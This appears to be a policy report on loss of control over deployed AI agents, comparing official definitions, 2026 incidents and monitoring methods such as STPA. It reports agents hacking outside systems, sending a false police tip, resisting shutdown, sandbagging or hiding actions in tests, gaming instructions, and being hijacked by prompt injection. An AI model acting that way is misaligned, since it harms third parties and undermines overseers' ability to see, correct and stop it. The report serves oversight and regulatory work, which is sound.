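# Loss of Control over Deployed AI Systems: What It Means as a National Risk and How Regulators Can Monitor for It

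## Why loss of control became a matter for governments

In AI policy, loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Official documents differ on how severe or lasting this must be to count. Until about 2025, governments that used the term mostly meant future systems. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that some of their systems had acted outside their instructions on other organisations' computers, and officials began to apply the term, or similar ones, to systems already in use.

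### Models, agents and the people around them

A model is a large mathematical function. Its developer adjusts billions of numerical settings, called parameters, until the function predicts text, code or images well. After that, the model only turns inputs into outputs. An agent is a model connected to software, often called scaffolding, that lets it act. The scaffolding passes the model's output to tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account, and returns the result to the model as its next input. This loop repeats until the task ends or something interrupts it.

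In NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the US standards institute and two federal security agencies define agents along the same lines: at least one generative model, plus scaffolding that equips it with tools to take a range of actions in pursuit of a goal. Their definition also covers larger systems in which software coordinates several sub-agents. ("Super intelligence" is the term US federal documents of late 2026 use for advanced AI. It does not imply that a system surpasses humans.)

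An agent's error may already be an action, such as a submitted form or a sent message, while a chatbot's error stays on a screen until somebody acts on it. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (钟言, 2026), a commentary on the website of the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, points out that even if every sentence a model produced were safe, the final result might not be, because an agent can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations into a sequence its designers never thought of.

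The developer that trains a model and the deployer that puts it to work are often different organisations. A bank, for example, might run a purchased model on its customers' accounts. The bank knows which accounts the agent can reach but little about how the model was trained, while the developer knows how it was trained but little about which accounts it can reach. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, calls for a clear statement of what developers, service providers and users are each responsible for. Sometimes one company fills every role, such as when an AI developer uses agents for its own internal work, and perhaps nobody outside it knows the system exists. Staff at these companies are the first to oversee the systems, followed by outside evaluators and public bodies. The public bodies include the UK's AI Security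 Institute, which tests models, and the EU's AI Office, which receives incident reports from the developers of the most powerful models.

Human oversight means being able to see what a system is doing, correct it and stop it. Seeing requires records that a person or another program reads. Correcting means changing the agent's instructions or permissions and repairing what it has done. Stopping means ending the activity and making sure it does not resume. Governments ask for much the same abilities in different terms. China's cyberspace regulator and other bodies issued guidelines in May 2026 that tell developers to get better at noticing when an agent behaves improperly, stepping in to block it and recovering afterwards, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). British guidance for regulators, cited in a House of Lords Library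 briefing for a January 2026 debate, treats the ability to intervene in a system and interrupt it as vital, however safe or autonomous the system is.

These abilities can fail separately. An operator may see an agent go wrong but have no quick way to stop it, or may have a working off switch but not realize it is needed. TC260 cites industry reports of models that kept working after a user told them to shut down, and of others that lowered their performance or concealed their actions during tests. Failing to notice a problem is arguably worse, since operators can't correct or stop it until they do. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control has already fallen behind what the systems can do.

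### Why companies cannot settle it alone

The company that runs an agent has the best view of it and the most direct means of stopping it, so there is some case for leaving the matter to companies. Some have also been fairly forthcoming. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a technical report and allowed an outside investigation after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Its competitor Anthropic published a long report on its own incidents, and six large companies signed a White House accord that commits them to controls and audits.

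This arrangement leaves out everybody else. An OpenAI agent breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts how an Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Neither the Australian government nor the police department had chosen to run the agent that reached it or had any say in the precautions around it. In the Australian case, the breached system and the evidence about the breach were also in different countries. 青原 (2026), in the *Qiushi* essay *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, argues more generally that AI risks cross borders and spread fast, and that no single country's safety controls and emergency response are enough to deal with them.

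Each company sees only its own records, so similar failures at four companies look like unrelated incidents until someone compares the records. A study that the UK government commissioned from the research organisation RAND, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), found that detection depended on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with limited validation by independent evaluators. Even that monitoring doesn't cover open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, because people can run and modify them without the developer seeing.

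Governments are not well placed to fill the gap alone. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes expertise in advanced AI as concentrated in a handful of companies while government tries to catch up (CNAS, 2025). In the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*, the lawyer Fiona Phillips describes "an imbalance of power" between developers and the institutions responsible for safety, which lack technical expertise and awareness of what happens inside the models.

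Independent evidence on loss of control is still limited. The Loss of Control Observatory, a project that the UK's AI Security Institute funds, logged more than 300 cases in July 2026, almost double the June figure, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026). The Observatory relies on users' posts on the social network X. Its count rises when systems misbehave more often, but also when more people use them or when the subject is in the news, as it was that July. It will also mostly miss what happens inside companies, where customers can't see it.

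Companies also have a motive to hide incidents. A candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer observes that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want exactly this information to establish what the company knew and when. Fischer and Presta find that companies mostly bear no responsibility when agents break out and hack, since the main US computer-crime statute requires proof of intentional access, and an agent acting by itself leaves no clear responsible party. Even so, companies most likely remain wary of disclosure because they cannot count on the law staying so lenient, and a detailed confession could help to change it. Disclosure could also damage their reputation with customers and investors. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI includes the principle that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing,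 evidently to address this problem.

In 2026, delay appears to have been a more common problem than outright concealment, although successful concealment would be missing from the record. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government about the Medicare portal, and then did so by email to a general public inbox. It later apologised and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings before its internal investigation was complete. There is no particular reason to doubt that OpenAI was waiting for the investigation to finish, but during that month the Australian government could not have distinguished a careful inquiry from a decision to withhold bad news.

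### How the term entered official language

Concern about machines escaping human direction is nearly as old as computer science, and the House of Lords Library cites Alan Turing on the subject. The concern reached a prominent intergovernmental text in November 2023, when the countries at the UK's AI Safety Summit signed the Bletchley declaration. They named "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as a possible source of substantial risk. That wording is vaguer than "loss of control", and the urgent need they described was mainly to better understand such risks and the possible responses to them. The British government also launched its AI Safety Institute during the summit and renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

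A second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, reaffirmed the safety commitments. The *International AI Safety Report*, which the countries at the first summit had commissioned, followed in January 2025. It distinguished two routes to loss of control: people may stop exercising proper oversight, or systems may actively undermine it. According to the report, some systems had begun to show rudimentary versions of the capabilities needed to undermine oversight. The Paris summit of February 2025 shifted the focus mostly to inclusivity and sustainability, and the UK did not sign its communiqué.

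By then national and regional documents were beginning to use the term and describe it in more detail. China's first AI safety framework, of September 2024, described a scenario in which future AI obtains outside resources on its own, replicates itself, develops self-awareness and seeks power, and so competes with humans for control. The September 2025 update added a sudden leap in intelligence to the scenario and made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. The EU's code of practice of July 2025 and California's frontier AI law of September 2025 both named loss of control or evasion of the developer's control among the risks that developers must address. In October 2025 Sir Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, included autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" in his annual threat update. He called this a potential future risk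 and said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios.

In January 2026 the House of Lords Library wrote that experts agreed current AI systems were not capable of undermining human control. The Hugging Face intrusion came about six months later. It changed the tone of official writing, though whether it refutes the Library's statement depends on what one means by control. In the month of the intrusion, 钟言 commented that something people had long feared had finally happened, and partly blamed an American approach that puts the market first and pays little attention to safety.

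In the United States, some of the groundwork was in place before the July incidents. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had called for adding AI to existing incident-response doctrine, on the grounds that critical services need a plan for when systems fail. In filings from March 2026, summarised by the Technology Policy Institute (2026), Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that existing federal definitions of a security incident do not fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Those definitions assume that the threat is to information or a computer system, but in this case the harm comes from a system its owner deliberately switched on. In May 2026, Raunak and Cihon (2026) were still "sketching the problem space" in *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation. The joint guidance appeared in October, with a separate definition for incidents in which the AI system is the source.

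### Where governments stand

The EU has gone furthest in binding law. Its AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) lists the four risks the code singles out: attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; sophisticated cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of human behaviour; and loss of control. The law's reach is unsettled. The AI Office has opened an investigation into the Hugging Face incident, but Fischer and Presta doubt that the Act's definition of a serious incident clearly covers it.

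The UK acknowledges the risk and studies it, but in January 2026 it had no AI-specific statute. Regulators apply existing law in each sector, guided by non-statutory principles. The governing Labour Party promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, but by December 2025 the responsible minister, Liz Kendall, was talking about action in specific areas instead of one big bill. According to the International Bar Association, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has since called for a single independent oversight body established by statute, though the committee was more concerned with biometric data and deepfakes than with AI agents escaping human control.

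China has warned about loss of control in strong terms, but the safety framework it published in September 2026 is not mandatory. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), still expects regulators to use it as a benchmark. The framework, now in its third version, keeps the principle of preventing loss of control and now names loss of control over agents' behaviour as a prominent risk. In July President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". The *Qiushi* essay of November went further. In it, 青原 wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion" and even threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the analyst Matt Sheehan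 considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs also cautions that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy, and that the essay does not call for slowing development.

The United States has voluntary guidance and a reporting demand with unclear legal force. The October document sets out ten practices, primarily for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The three agencies add only that the practices "may also apply" to deployers, so the document offers less to a bank or hospital running someone else's agent than to an AI laboratory. Hoefer reports that the White House's new Super Intelligence Force also said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Fischer and Presta find no federal law that clearly requires such reports,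 and the duties that do exist come largely from states such as California. On 20 November, a day after meeting Xi, President Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. China's short account of the meeting adds little detail.

### From misbehaviour to halt

NIST, NSA and CISA divide incident management into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. These stages cover the company's role. A regulator depends on a longer series of steps, most of which other people control.

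When an agent does something nobody instructed it to do, software has to record the action in useful detail, somewhere the agent cannot alter it. A monitor, usually another program and often another AI model, has to pick that record out from a large volume of ordinary activity and raise an alarm, and a person has to take the alarm seriously. The company then has to report to a public authority. The authority, or someone it trusts, investigates which agent acted, who was running it, what it touched and whether copies are doing the same elsewhere. Finally, somebody halts the system and keeps it halted until the company has dealt with the cause.

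A delay at any step holds up every later step, and the remedy depends on which step was slow. The false tip reached the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and the police heard in early October, so most of the delay came before detection. In the Australian portal case, the month-long delay that Fischer and Presta describe began after OpenAI had discovered the breach. A strict reporting deadline that starts at discovery would have helped Australia but done almost nothing for Philadelphia, where the remedy was better monitoring.

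The last steps can happen in a different order. A company can halt an agent long before any official hears of it, and the US agencies list shutdown ahead of notifying the government. But a government cannot order a halt to activity it does not know about. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail completely if a system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. Delays in raising the alarm or reporting the problem therefore leave less time to stop the system.

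## What policy documents mean by loss of control

Someone has to decide that an event counts as a loss of control before anyone can report it or respond to it, but official documents give little guidance on how to decide. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public sources, quotes a policy practitioner who calls the term "poorly defined to date". The loosest reading includes a chatbot getting around one of its guardrails, while the strictest covers only events from which humanity has little hope of recovering.

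Regulators in other fields also use the phrase, but they mean quite different things by it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for a definition to borrow and found that loss of control can mean an aircraft leaving its intended flight path, a missing radioactive source or unauthorised access to personal data. These meanings were of little use to them, partly because other industries have not yet had to deal with a machine that itself drives the loss of control.

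### Four definitions compared

The EU's code of practice has the broadest wording. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines loss of control as the risk that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Losing any one of these abilities is enough. The code lists possible origins, including deception, self-replication and resistance to having goals changed, but the definition does not require damage or permanence. Elsewhere, the code lists difficulty of reversal as one of six features that can contribute to a risk being "systemic".

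Taken alone, that sentence covers fairly ordinary failures. Stix and colleagues argue that it could apply to a coding system that wiped a company's production database after explicit instructions to change nothing. But the rest of the code narrows the scope considerably. It defines "model" as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and the experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have one. A systemic risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale, so one deleted database would probably not qualify.

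The international report on AI safety defines loss of control much more narrowly. Its January 2025 edition described systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left it unclear whether the definition covered cases where recovery was possible but ruinously expensive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) resolves this by specifying that regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". It also separates these scenarios from the unintended behaviour of present-day systems.

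A serious failure at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how high this bar is, because the clean-up was far from "extremely costly". According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), on 28 July 2026 the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test and found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the institute then worked with GitHub, a site for sharing code, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had dealt with.

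Somani and colleagues at RAND use an intermediate definition, in which loss of control means that human oversight fails "to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. Because the consequences need only be potentially catastrophic, officials can act before a catastrophe occurs. But they must then judge what might have happened, and two sensible officials could judge the same event differently.

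In their October guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA define a smaller unit, the control incident, in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits an operator has set on a task, even implicitly, or the measures that keep humans able to oversee it. An incident can happen during development, testing or use, and need not affect anyone outside the company. The agencies have not yet said how to score severity, so each company has to decide what "significant" means.

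| Source | Must harm occur? | Must the loss be lasting? | Must the system intend it? | What kind of AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | No, but the risk must be one with significant impact on the EU market | No | No | A general-purpose model with systemic risk |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Not expressly | Yes, or extremely costly to reverse | No, though the discussion centres on systems that undermine control | One or more general-purpose systems, far more capable than those of early 2026 |
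| Somani and colleagues | The consequences must be potentially catastrophic | No | No | An autonomous, general-purpose system |
| NIST, NSA and CISA | No | No | No, but nobody may have directed the action | One or more agents |

None of the four requires proof that a system meant to escape, which investigators would struggle to provide. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes deception and similar capabilities purely by a system's outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about consciousness or inner experience. An investigator can therefore record that a system disabled a monitor without determining why.

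Other definitions vary more widely. A 2025 bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal includes cases where a system operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended, pursues goals different from theirs, or behaves unpredictably enough to harm humanity. It is unclear whether the last condition also applies to the earlier ones. A statement that experts signed in Shanghai the same year applies the term only where systems outside anyone's control pose "catastrophic and existential risks". Stix and colleagues, who collected these definitions, also found disagreement over how capable the machine must be. Some researchers have in mind a superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

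The US guidance and the EU code also define "near miss" differently. In the US guidance, a near miss is an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of becoming a control incident. In the EU code, it is an event that could have become a serious incident but didn't, and serious incidents involve harms such as injury or damage to property. An agent that breaks out of its limits but causes no such harm would therefore be a full control incident under the US guidance and at most a near miss under the EU code. Anyone comparing US and EU figures would need to correct for this difference.

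### Apollo's three grades

Stix and colleagues respond to the disagreement by sorting events into three grades. The lowest, deviation, covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are relatively easy to contain. Bounded loss of control covers events that cause great damage and that people can contain only with difficulty, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control covers events that are permanent and as severe as possible, such as human extinction.

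The grade depends on severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, which involves both preventing the system from taking further unintended actions and halting any process it has already started. One of these tasks can be much harder than the other. For example, an operator might switch off an agent within seconds of its sending thousands of mistaken payment orders, but need days to stop the payments. Persistence doesn't include how hard it is to repair the damage. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to stopping a row of dominoes halfway through its fall, without standing the fallen ones up again.

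To place existing ideas about loss of control on the scale, the reviewers examined 130 works and found 40 relevant scenarios. Only 12 were concrete enough for them to estimate an economic cost, which they used as a proxy for severity. They had no separate figures for persistence, so they used the same estimate for that. Their graph therefore cannot distinguish a terrible event that ends in a minute from a milder one that nobody can stop if both have the same estimated cost. They accept that cost may not be a perfect proxy and invite better methods.

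Their scale runs from 0, at a cost of one dollar, to 100, at $550 trillion:

score = 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Each tenfold rise in cost adds a little under seven points. The boundary between deviation and bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion, or 62 points. Stix and colleagues based it on a 2011 national risk assessment and adjusted for inflation. In that assessment, the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost $1 billion or more, but they set the threshold at $100 million for floods, earthquakes and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure. If Stix and colleagues had used the lower figure, an agent that did $500 million of damage to a power grid would count as a bounded loss of control instead of a deviation.

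The least expensive of the 12 scenarios cost $30 billion, more than twenty times the boundary. No scenario fell in the lowest grade, where nearly all the incidents of 2026 would presumably belong. The false tip to the Philadelphia police and the breach of Australia's Medicare portal would most likely both be deviations, although a government would want to treat them very differently. Apollo's grades look more useful for deciding when an event has become a national emergency than for sorting reports as they arrive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* uses five levels instead.

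### Active and passive loss

Researchers call the two routes in the January 2025 international report active loss, where a system undermines oversight, and passive loss, where people stop exercising it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes how competitive pressure and strong trust in AI might cause passive loss by leading people to hand over important decisions, which then become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee effectively or intervene in. Passive loss can occur even if the systems follow their instructions throughout.

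Active loss can happen without a system seeking power. The same paper concentrates on power-seeking systems because a system that resists correction is harder to recover from than one that is merely unpredictable. But its definition also allows for unpredictable systems and systems that someone deliberately designed to get around oversight.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* limits its chapter on loss of control to the active form, and a footnote refers readers interested in passive loss to a chapter on human autonomy. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts the Report's definition word for word but also applies it to passive loss. Its category of "accidental" loss of control covers societies that have become too dependent on AI to switch it off, as well as groups of agents that interact too fast for people to intervene.

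Gruetzemacher's division between adversarial systems and accidental processes matters in practice because an official who mistakes one for the other might choose a response that works badly. An adversarial system adapts to whatever people do to stop it, while an accidental process ends once someone breaks the connection that sustains it.

Evidence about passive loss comes mostly from studies of individuals. One study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower three months after they began working with it. In an experiment with 2,784 participants, people were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. These results make it plausible that staff will get worse at supervising AI systems, but they fall far short of showing that a whole institution can lose its ability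 to govern itself. The Report calls such wider effects "highly speculative".

Researchers also disagree about how quickly control would be lost. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) found that some picture a powerful system suddenly breaking out of a laboratory, while others expect dependence on AI to build up over years. The Institute for Security and Technology considers a gradual loss of control more likely. If that is right, a definition that requires a dramatic event could miss most of the process.

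### When an attacker gives the instructions

The US definition has an exclusion that the other three lack. It counts an action as "uninstructed" only if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. In one form of prompt injection, an attacker hides a command in a web page, and an agent that reads the page carries it out. NIST, NSA and CISA treat the agent's action as instructed, even though its owner never wanted it. They take the same view of a model that someone has deliberately given a backdoor, a hidden way to make it misbehave.

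The exclusion reflects the difference between a control incident, which starts with the AI system, and a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or information is the target. The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident covers unlawful threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or systems, along with violations of law or security policy. A hijacked agent is a compromised system under this definition, and security teams already have procedures for handling one.

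An event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without being directed to. But a control incident can occur without a breach of any computer. The agencies' examples include financial transactions, messages to outsiders and movements of physical machinery, all unauthorised.

A disclosure by OpenAI on 25 September 2026 shows why officials need both ideas. Huamani and Burke (2026), in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*, report that the company's agents had interacted in unexpected ways with two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, and with Census Bureau data. OpenAI found no use of the commission's credentials, no access to non-public information there and no evidence of a compromise. It said that notifying an organisation did not mean a security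 incident had occurred. All of this may be correct, but it doesn't establish whether the agents went beyond the limits of their task. If an official had asked only about security incidents, OpenAI could truthfully have said it found none.

The exclusion is hard to apply quickly. In the first hours, a company may know only that its agent did something strange. Finding out whether a planted instruction caused it could take days, and waiting for the answer before deciding whom to tell would delay notification. Companies may also prefer to be seen as victims of an attack rather than as owners of an agent that misbehaved on its own, so a regulator would have some reason to check claims of hijacking.

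The agencies say that attacker-directed actions are not "the primary cause" of a control incident, which leaves some room for interpretation. If an agent followed a planted instruction and then went well beyond it, the further actions would presumably count as a control incident.

In May, Raunak and Cihon had categorized incidents differently. They distinguished incidents in which AI is the object of an attack, such as prompt injection and model theft, from those in which it is the subject, meaning that its use or failure causes harm. The second category included both malfunctions and deliberate misuse, such as a state using an AI service for cyber operations. The October definition excludes misuse, because a person directs it, but no longer requires harm.

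### Four test cases

The table applies the definitions to four invented cases. The entries are interpretations, since no court or regulator has ruled on these exact facts.

| Case | EU code | International report, 2026 | RAND | US control incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent files a real form instead of a practice one | Arguable | No | No, unless the result could be catastrophic | Probably, if the action is significant |
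| Hidden instructions hijack an agent | Arguable | No | Only if the result could be catastrophic | No, mainly a cybersecurity incident |
| Criminals run a stolen model | Arguable | No | Arguable | No, unless the model took itself |
| An agency can no longer work without its AI | Arguable | Not in its main discussion | Arguable | No |

Whether the EU code's definition applies is arguable in every row, because the answer depends largely on how "humans" and "reliably" are read. In almost any failure, somebody could not reliably direct the model. The code's other conditions, on capability and market impact, would probably exclude most real examples of the first case and many of the second.

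A contractor might ask an AI agent to practise filing a tax return, and the agent might file it on the live system. Something similar happened in a test by Irregular, an outside company that evaluates OpenAI's models. According to Axios, the models had internet access by mistake. The exercise used an invented company, and the models hacked a live website that happened to share its name.

Only the US definition fits the tax return case well, though "uninstructed" is slightly awkward because the contractor did ask the agent to file a form, and the agent filed it in the wrong place. But a task can have implicit limits, and the agencies' examples of control incidents include an agent exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error. So the contractor's mistake in connecting the agent to the live system would not automatically exclude the event. If someone caught the return just before the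 agent submitted it, that would be a near miss.

Under the US definition, an agent hijacked by an attacker is a case for the cybersecurity team. The international report's definition also excludes it from loss of control, because the system must be outside *anyone's* control and here the attacker has control. The distinction may matter little to the bank or hospital that owns the agent, since it has lost the ability to direct its own system. Its first steps would be much the same whoever was to blame. It would cut off the agent's access, preserve the records and warn the people affected. A regulator could reasonably accept the same initial report for hijacking and loss of control, and classify the event later.

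In the stolen-model case, criminals have copied a model's weights (its parameters) and run the model on their own computers. The developer's loss is effectively permanent, since nobody can recall every copy of a file. But the criminals can direct, modify and switch off their copy, so someone is in control of it. Whether the EU definition applies depends on whether "humans" means the developer or anyone at all. The code covers the theft either way, because its glossary uses a single term for weights leaving secure storage, whether an intruder or the model itself moved them.

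Under the US guidance, it is a cybersecurity incident if an intruder steals a model's weights, but a control incident if the model copies them out without instruction. After a theft, the criminals are in effect the model's operator, so an agent that obeys them causes no control incident, however much harm it does. An agent that disobeys them might cause one, but the criminals are unlikely to report it.

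**The dependent agency.** A benefits agency uses an AI system to decide claims, and the staff who once assessed them by hand have left or forgotten how. The system works as intended and has caused no incidents. The agency can still switch it off, but only by stopping payments to everyone, so it has little practical power to do so.

This is passive loss, and most of the documents barely address it. The US definition applies only when a system acts without instruction. The EU code binds the model's developer, who may not know that the agency has let its own skills lapse. Stix and colleagues left human disempowerment out of their grades because it was too uncertain. Gruetzemacher includes overdependence, but only where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and one agency's overdependence would hardly qualify. It's hard to see who would currently have to tell a regulator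 about this agency.

The cases suggest that no single definition will serve every purpose. A regulator that used the international report's wording as its trigger for reporting would probably have received no reports in 2026, and would learn of a qualifying event only when it was already extremely difficult to reverse. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's wording, the regulator could receive a report every time a program did more than its operator intended. Stix and colleagues worry that officials may miss early warnings, or may hear so many false alarms that they stop believing in the risk.

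A low threshold, such as the US "control incident", which includes near misses, seems better suited to reporting, while a high one is better suited to emergency powers, where acting wrongly could itself do serious damage. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when an incident should trigger an emergency response, and they asked governments to establish a shared definition and criteria for detection. A shared definition would make reports easier to compare, but it would need at least two levels, and governments would have to say what people must do at each level.

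### The case for starting with human institutions

Most of these definitions concern whether people can constrain an AI system. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is too narrow. It defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and gives the example of a farmer who has a great harvest but still goes hungry because he can't cook. On this view, control over machines matters mostly because it helps people get what they need, and people can lose the ability to do that while still controlling the machines.

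Chin and colleagues set out four conditions for a person, organisation or society to be in control:

- It can set goals and change them.
- It can sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene, in a loop that keeps running.
- It has enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in its way, which they call requisite variety.
- The goals of its parts fit well enough with each other and with the goals of the whole.

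AI can undermine any of these even when it follows its instructions. When AI-generated fake evidence floods a court, the court may no longer have the capacity to judge cases properly, even though no AI system has escaped human control. An organisation that dismisses staff in the mistaken belief that AI can replace them has fewer ways to respond when something goes wrong. Chin and colleagues conclude that humans can lose control without any AI gaining it, and that this can happen with AI far less capable than superintelligence. They think the potential for such losses has existed for a long time.

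They also say that any claim about control should specify who has it and at what level. This clears up much of the confusion over the stolen model, where the developer has lost control and the criminals have gained it. It also helps with the dependent agency, which is still in control in their sense if it reliably reaches its goals with the help of AI. The agency might begin to lose control when legislators change the rules for a benefit and nobody on the staff can make the system apply the new rules, or check that it has.

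This seems like a fair criticism of the official definitions, but it would be hard to base a reporting duty on it. A reporting duty needs an event that a particular person can observe at a particular time, so that the deadline can run from that moment and an inspector can later check whether the company met it. The US definition provides for this by beginning with "an occurrence". A gradual decline in the courts' ability to judge evidence has no obvious date, and it's not clear who would have to report it.

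Enforcement would also be awkward. Chin and colleagues deliberately let the meaning of "plausible" and "reliable" depend on the context and on whoever sets the goal. That is sensible in a general theory, but in a legal duty it would let a declining institution still count as being in control by setting itself easier goals.

A regulator could instead inspect for institutional decline. Barrett and colleagues apply safety engineering methods to AI that distinguish a hazard, a system state that can lead to a loss, from the loss itself. They report that most writers on the subject treat loss of control as a hazardous state, while a minority consider it a harm in itself. The dependent agency is in a hazardous state even if every payment so far has been correct, and an inspector can look for that state before anything goes wrong.

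The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions "reliance drills" as one possible way for organisations to check whether staff depend too heavily on AI. For example, a benefits agency might have its staff decide a sample of claims without AI once a year and record how many they get right. A regulator could then require the agency to report any result below an agreed level.

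## How control over a deployed system fails, and how limits on deployment help

To find a hazardous state before it leads to a loss, an inspector needs to know where to look. Engineers in older safety-critical industries have a method for this, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), which treats safety as a problem of control. It is based on the engineer Nancy Leveson's theory, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). According to STAMP, a system is safe as long as it stays within certain limits, called safety constraints, and accidents happen when the people and machinery meant to keep it there fail to do so. Barrett and colleagues apply STPA to AI.

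### The control loop

STPA models a system as one or more control loops. For a deployed AI system, the controller is usually a team of people with a goal and a picture of what the system is doing. The team acts on the system through actuators, such as new instructions, software updates or a shutdown command. Sensors, such as logs and samples of the system's output, show what happened. The team uses this information to correct its picture and choose its next action. Each step takes time, and the system may keep acting in the meantime.

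Analysts begin by listing the possible losses and hazards. They then draw the control loops and ask how each of the controller's actions could be unsafe. For example, operators might fail to give a shutdown command, give it when nothing is wrong, give it too late, or restart the agent before anyone has fixed the fault. Finally, the analysts work out why each of these might happen.

Many older methods are designed to find parts that break. They suit AI systems less well, because an accident can happen while every part does what its designers intended, such as when an agent makes changes faster than a diligent reviewer can read them. Estimating probabilities is also difficult. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that there is no established way to break loss of control into measurable steps, and no catastrophic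 case from which to calculate a frequency. STPA requires neither the steps nor the frequency, but it relies heavily on judgement, so two competent teams could draw different control loops for the same company and find different hazards.

### Where the loop breaks

A failure of control can begin with an unclear instruction. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, warned the public about an agent that had taken an unexpected shortcut. According to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions*, the agent removed another customer from a waiting list to achieve what its user had asked for. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) calls this specification gaming, and says that ambiguous instructions and poorly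 enforced boundaries make unexpected actions more likely. The user presumably never thought to tell the agent not to interfere with other customers' places, an instruction a human assistant would hardly have needed. Regulators can make the same mistake on a larger scale by issuing safety rules that are too vague for operators to apply.

Even with clear instructions, staff may misunderstand the agent. If they underestimate it, they will probably choose safeguards designed for a weaker system, and if they overestimate it, they may rely on it for work it can't do. Carlucci and colleagues studied a coding agent inside a generic AI company, a case they reconstructed from public documents. When the company upgrades the model, the agent's behaviour changes overnight, but the monitoring is still tuned to the old model. Staff's understanding of the agent also comes partly from the agent's own output.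 A reviewer who reads its explanation alongside its code tends to check whether the code does what the explanation says, rather than judging the code independently. Carlucci and colleagues expect this to affect careful reviewers as well as hurried ones.

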